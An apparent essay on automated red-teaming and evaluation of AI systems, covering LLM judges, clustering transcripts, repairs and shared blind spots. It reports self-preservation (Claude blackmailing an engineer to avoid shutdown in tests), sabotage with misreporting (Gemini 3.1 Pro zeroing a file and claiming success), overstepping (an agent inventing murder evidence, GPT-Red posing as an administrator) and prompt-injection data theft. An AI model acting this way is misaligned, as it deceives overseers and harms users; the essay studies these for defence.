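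In the tests that Anthropic describes in detail, Claude was searching the web, analysing scientific data, filling in forms or collecting data, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). None of these tests was meant to provoke an attack. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as instructed, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

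That label is useful for reviewing old transcripts because it covers incidents that look quite different. A reviewer using it would probably have missed the police tip, though, since Claude faced no obstacle. Anthropic also thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have avoided some of the failures. That is probably true, but a list of forbidden actions, like any hazard list, covers only what people think to include, and they had thought of purchases and passwords but not murder tips.

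### Asking what is strange

The alternative is to ask the judge an open question instead of having it check for deception, rudeness and leaks. The question could be whether anything happened that the user, the developer or an outsider would object to if they knew about it. Almost any sensible reader would object to an AI that invents evidence in a murder case, even without a rule against it.

Asking open questions about stored transcripts has already worked. Sheshadri and colleagues found invented user messages this way after thousands of investigations had missed them. The automated review that would have caught calculator hacking at OpenAI was also not limited to known problems.

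Open questions also produce more false alarms, because much of what people ask chatbots to do is strange. If an open question led the judge to flag 5% of good transcripts instead of 1%, the team with 100,000 transcripts would have 5,000 flags to check.

Clustering can reduce the number of transcripts a person has to read. Software converts a summary of each transcript into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and then groups the summaries whose numbers are close. If it sorts the 1,009 flagged transcripts from the earlier example into 30 groups and a person reads three from each, the reading takes 15 hours instead of 168. If one group consists of crime scenes written for novels, the reader can dismiss the whole group after three examples.

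How well this works depends on how the real failures are grouped. If all nine form a group of their own, the reader is certain to find them. If they are scattered among groups of about 34 false alarms, the reader has a 9% chance of seeing any particular one and a 57% chance of seeing at least one. So clustering works well for a new failure that has happened several times in a similar way, but is much less reliable for one that has happened once.

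The team also has to choose what the summaries describe. A summary of the railway assistant's double refund would stand out only if it included the payments. For agents, it therefore seems better to group transcripts by what the agent did than by what it wrote.

Comparing two versions of a model can also help people spot a failure they haven't defined in advance. If a group of similar conversations makes up 0.1% of the total with the old version and 2% with the new one, somebody should read a few of them, even if each looks harmless by itself. With GPT-4o, such a comparison might have shown a jump in replies that open with praise, which would have given the uneasy testers specific evidence for their concern.

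### Dividing the judging between people and models

People are better placed than models to decide whether something odd matters, but they can't read millions of transcripts. The usual compromise is to have a model pick out candidates and a person decide which ones matter, which works only if the person really does make the decision.

Park and colleagues tested an arrangement of this kind with 71 people who tried to make a shopping chatbot fail, both with and without AI help. One AI assistant suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and a third drafted the report. The person made the final judgment. With the assistants, the average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks.

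That is a large improvement in generating failures. The results for judging are less encouraging, since people often accepted the assistant's verdicts and draft reports with little change. This may be reasonable when the verdict is correct. The suggestions introduced people to new kinds of attack, but could also narrow what they tried afterwards. Each person had either all the assistants or none, so the comparison can't isolate the contribution of any one assistant.

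A person who defers to the model adds little as a second judge. Suppose the model misses 30% of failures, and a careful person reading the same transcripts would catch half of those. Together they miss 15%. If the person instead accepts the model's verdict four times out of five, they miss 27%. Asking people for their own verdict before they see the model's would avoid this, though it takes longer.

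Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI in companies. The interviewees wanted to know what an audit had covered and how it had produced each finding, and they thought the auditing agents themselves needed testing.

Judges should also be tested because they may act against a user's instructions. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that do this, including by mislabelling a transcript. A judge that mislabelled transcripts in this way would corrupt the results of every search that relied on it. Using a judge from a different developer than the target's probably lowers this risk, and may also make the two less likely to share a blind spot.

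Checking the transcripts that a judge passed is a poor way to measure what it misses. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, only one failure remains among the roughly 99,000 that the judge didn't flag, and a person who read 300 of them would almost certainly not find it. A better way is to add transcripts with known failures and count how many the judge flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, its sensitivity for failures like those is probably between 78% and 97%. The team can learn about unfamiliar failures this way only if someone else writes the planted ones and the judge's instructions don't mention them.

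## What happens after failures are found

When an AI agent finds a bug, users remain at risk until someone fixes it, and some fixes don't work. Automated search could even make the problem worse. A fix may cover only the examples the search produced, or hide the behaviour from the test that found it. Similar models may miss the same failures, and large totals from a search may make people too confident.

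### Finding failures and preventing them

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares debug testing, in which the tester looks for bugs where they seem most likely, with operational testing, which uses the inputs the program will get in real use. The earlier studies of random and partition testing had mostly measured the chance of triggering at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues assume that developers repair every failure the tests reveal, and measure how often the repaired program then fails in use, which they call its delivered reliability.

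Neither approach is always better. Debug testing works well when testers guess correctly where the bugs are, but it can waste effort on failures that almost never happen in use.

Suppose the railway assistant has one common fault, which makes it misquote a fare in 1,000 of every million conversations, and 50 rare faults, each of which causes one failure per million. A red team that specialises in strange conversations finds and removes all 50 rare faults but misses the common one. This reduces failures by less than 5%, from 1,050 per million conversations to 1,000. Another team instead tests the original assistant in 10,000 ordinary conversations. It almost certainly finds the common fault and probably finds none of the rare ones, but fixing that one fault cuts failures by about 95%.

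Frankl and colleagues consider how often a program fails but not the consequences. Suppose each failure costs £2, except that one of the 50 rare faults deletes a day's bookings and costs £500,000. Per million conversations, the common fault costs £2,000 and the rare ones cost about £500,100. By removing the rare faults, the red team has prevented more than 99% of the expected loss. To judge what a search has achieved, a team therefore needs to estimate how much harm each fault does as well as how often it occurs.

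The model also assumes that a repair causes no new failures, which is doubtful for language models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven ways of training a model to give similar answers to related inputs, using 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, so a team that measured only reward hacking would have recorded a success.

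### Repairing examples without removing the cause

Suppose the railway's developers collect 500 conversations in which a passenger switches to Welsh and gets a second refund, and train the assistant to handle them correctly. The assistant may learn to check whether it has already paid, or it may learn only to be careful in Welsh and still pay twice when someone switches to Polish. The developers can't find out which has happened by rerunning the 500 conversations, so they need to test the assistant on conversations they left out of the training, such as ones that switch to Polish.

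*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google's researchers used three automated methods to write prompt injections that made Gemini 2.0 send a user's private data to an attacker. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe replies. When they replayed 1,799 old attack prompts, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. None of these prompts used a tool from the training data, so the training seemed to generalise well.

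The researchers then let the attack methods adapt to the new model. The most successful method worked 53.6% of the time through email, which the training had covered, and 94.6% of the time through calendar entries, which it had not. Without this second test, they write, they would have "incorrectly concluded" that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

The repair still helped, cutting the average success rate of fresh attacks across the three methods and two tools from 89% to 42%. But the size of the drop varied widely. On calendar entries, the success rate of a method that builds attacks from random-looking text fell from 98.6% to zero, while that of the best method, which writes ordinary language, fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

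A repair looks more effective than it is if the same generator supplies both the training examples and the test. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), fine-tuning a model on discovered attacks cut their success rate from 100% to 33.7%, and the attacker needed about five times as many queries. Since the same method generated the attacks before and after the repair, the result gives little indication of how the model would fare against a different attacker.

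OpenAI has stronger evidence that repairs can generalise. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red but held back the more successful half, along with one set of tasks from each area and everything involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-back group, and 89% in the best one. It also resisted every attack people had written for a 2025 competition. When GPT-Red devised new attacks on GPT-5.6 in similar scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. This last test has the same weakness as the one on personas, because the training attacks also came from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

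Some defences may not need training examples of every attack technique. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a version of a defence trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% for a version also trained on human-written and computer-optimised attacks.

These experiments show that repairs can carry over to new wording, tools and methods of attack. They provide much less evidence that repairs carry over to new kinds of harm, because the attackers still pursued familiar goals such as stealing data. For example, a model that resists every prompt injection could still pay a refund twice.

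### Hiding a behaviour from the test

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it sometimes did. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to train this out. They first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on replies in which the AI resisted the temptation. The model's rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also included the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data brought it down to about 1%.

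However, training on scenarios similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of repair risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. After such training, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

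Suppose a team has 200 scenarios that tempt its model to misbehave, and the model does so in 20% of them. If the team trains on all 200 and the rate drops to zero, the model could still misbehave 20% of the time in other situations, and the team would have lost its only way to measure that. Keeping 100 scenarios out of training helps only if they differ from the other 100 in more than names and details.

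Kutasov and colleagues also found a better fix, which was to train the model on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of material imitating those tests, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its replies to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

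This is evidence that training on findings doesn't always hide them, but other experiments show that it easily can. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and then misbehave in unrelated conversations. They tried to repair such models with up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad data, for instance by asking for the answer as computer code.

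Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. The model gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The repairs still helped, often lowering the rate of misbehaviour even when the trigger was present. The experiments are small and artificial, although real training data may well contain a few bad examples among many good ones.

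A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that almost never misbehaved on evaluations. It misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with noticing a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

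Counting how often models mention a test is a poor way to measure the problem. In six open models, Heidari and colleagues found internal activity that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations, but this activity had almost no relation to how often the models mentioned a test. In the two models they followed through training, the distinction was present at the start and became clearer after fine-tuning.

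*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a team can't tell from test results alone whether a model has learned the test too narrowly or is behaving well for strategic reasons. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests letting evaluators examine a model during training, because behaviour visible earlier may leave no trace in the finished version. This seems particularly useful given AuditBench's finding that training models not to confess made their planted behaviours harder to find.

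### Blind spots that models share

When similar language models write the tests and judge the results, they may overlook the same things. The best measurements concern judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave ten judges pairs of replies and asked which was better. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A panel of n judges with an average correlation of r provides about as much information as

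n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For this panel the formula gives 10/2.85 ≈ 3.5. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, counting every vote as independent made a difference look statistically significant when a more careful test did not.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 4.9% of cases, so the second judge repeats roughly three fifths of the first one's mistakes.

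Some of this overlap may come from errors in the reference answers, because accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong answer and appear to make the same mistake. When Hossain and colleagues altered up to 10% of the reference answers, the correlation barely changed, but they report this check for the ten weaker judges, which made mistakes much more often.

It is unclear how much a team gains by using a judge from another developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found that sharing a developer made almost no difference among the strongest models, with an average correlation of 0.42 across developers and 0.40 between versions of Gemini. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so the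 problem may grow.

Combining strong and weak judges helped more. The errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. That was still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved by themselves, so greater independence doesn't always make up for lower accuracy. Using a different kind of software as a judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another type of judge.

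Shared blind spots are most harmful when one model is supposed to catch what another missed. Suppose a generator can produce half of all kinds of failure and a judge can recognise half. The search finds a quarter of all kinds if the two halves are unrelated, and half if they are the same. But in the second case, adding another generator and judge with the same blind spots would find nothing new, while a pair with unrelated blind spots could find some of the rest.

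A target's failures may also be concentrated in areas that similar models overlook, and the search would then find very few of them. Researchers have measured agreement between judges much more than they have measured this problem. Bloom's results at least suggest that different generators have different gaps, since GPT-5 barely brought out a quirk that three other models exposed easily.

### Counts, coverage and confidence

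The claim that large numbers make people overconfident is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Some cases are suggestive. OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after giving good test results more weight than its expert testers' unease, and some developers stopped paying attention to projects they had enrolled in OSS-Fuzz. The replayed attacks on Gemini could easily have misled Google. But these cases don't show that a larger number of tests caused the confidence, or that teams with big automated searches spend less time on unlisted risks.

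Researchers could test this claim by giving safety reviewers the same description of a system, telling some that it had passed 1,000 tests and others that it had passed a million similar ones, and asking how they would spend the next month. If the second group planned to spend less time on new kinds of failure, that would be good evidence for the claim.

Safety reports do warn against overconfidence. Anthropic had an unrestricted version of Claude Mythos 5.1 run simulated influence campaigns, and it scored in the range associated with higher risk. The company called the result inconclusive because the model had nearly reached the top of the scale and the people it was influencing were simulated. But that score was unwelcome, and a company has less reason to doubt a welcome one. Kutasov and colleagues give a better example by cautioning that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail tests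 does not guarantee safety in other situations.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why that caution is sensible. After Anthropic had greatly reduced blackmail in its models, the researchers explored other scenarios and found four more types of failure in models from several developers. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional AI company. It secretly overwrote a file with zeros so the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded.

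Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never did, but Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these results as a ranking. They had developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version most likely to provoke sabotage from it. Also, 20 runs without sabotage can't rule out a rate as high as 14%.

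### Rechecking and expert time

Automation's advantage is clearest after a team has found a failure. The team can save the conversation as a regression test and run it on every new version to see whether the failure has returned. Suppose the railway's team has saved 500 failures that each occur about one time in twenty. Running each test 59 times, enough for a 95% chance of seeing the failure if it is still there, takes 29,500 conversations. A person spending five minutes on each conversation would need more than a year of full-time work for every new version, while software could run them all overnight.

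Repeating broader audits can also show that a new model is worse than an old one. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on an automated audit. Mythos 5.1, audited later, did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A small change in an average doesn't show whether rare failures have become more or less common, but it is a reason to look further.

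Google's repeated tests showed that Gemini's resistance to prompt injection did not improve as quickly as its general abilities, which had improved dramatically since early 2024. Testing a single version could not have shown this. Some versions that were better at following instructions were easier to attack, presumably because they were also better at following the attacker's instructions.

These tests stay useful only if developers don't train on all of them. A developer can train on some saved failures and keep others only for testing, but the model will then learn nothing from those.

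Automation could also free experts to investigate odd findings. Majumdar and colleagues criticize current practice, but they agree that much of what people call red-teaming could be automated. Lynch and colleagues worked in roughly this way, thinking of scenarios, having Petri run them, and reading the transcripts themselves. Companies may not generally use the time they save like this. If an automated search produces hundreds of false alarms, experts may end up with less time than before.

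### Failures outside the model

Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming focuses too narrowly on the model. They want it to cover seven stages of a system's life, which are the original idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Before anyone builds a system, a red team could ask whether the job needs AI at all and who might be worse off. During design, it could ask how users might come to rely on the system too much and whether the planned human oversight is practical. They say that after red-teaming, the company should track each finding, fix the serious problems and check that the fixes cause no new ones. They consider red-teaming without this follow-up "merely a performative exercise".

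Automated attackers can also test the system around a model. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red attack an AI agent that set prices and ordered stock for a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This answers part of the objection, since the attack exploited the way the business checked who was giving orders. But people had chosen all three goals, and none of them required GPT-Red to examine whether an AI should be able to change prices without approval.

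Companies can also limit the damage from failures they haven't found. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of undiscovered software vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. Spring starts from a theorem in computer science that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about how programs behave, and concludes that organisations should concentrate on distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand failures.

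Searching for vulnerabilities is worthwhile even if the supply is unlimited, because some are much easier to find or more harmful than others. Spring quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who thinks that removing the easy-to-find ones greatly improves security. But an unlimited supply is a reason not to make an empty list of known failures the goal.

Google's results support using several kinds of protection together. With training alone, the most successful attack through calendar entries worked 94.6% of the time. When the model's instructions included a warning not to reveal private information, the attack worked 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which lacked that training, and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had it.

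The railway's most reliable fix may be outside the language model. If the payment software allows only one refund per ticket, it will block the second payment whether the assistant makes the mistake in Welsh, in Polish or in any other situation. The developers can add that rule without knowing that a change of language triggers the failure.
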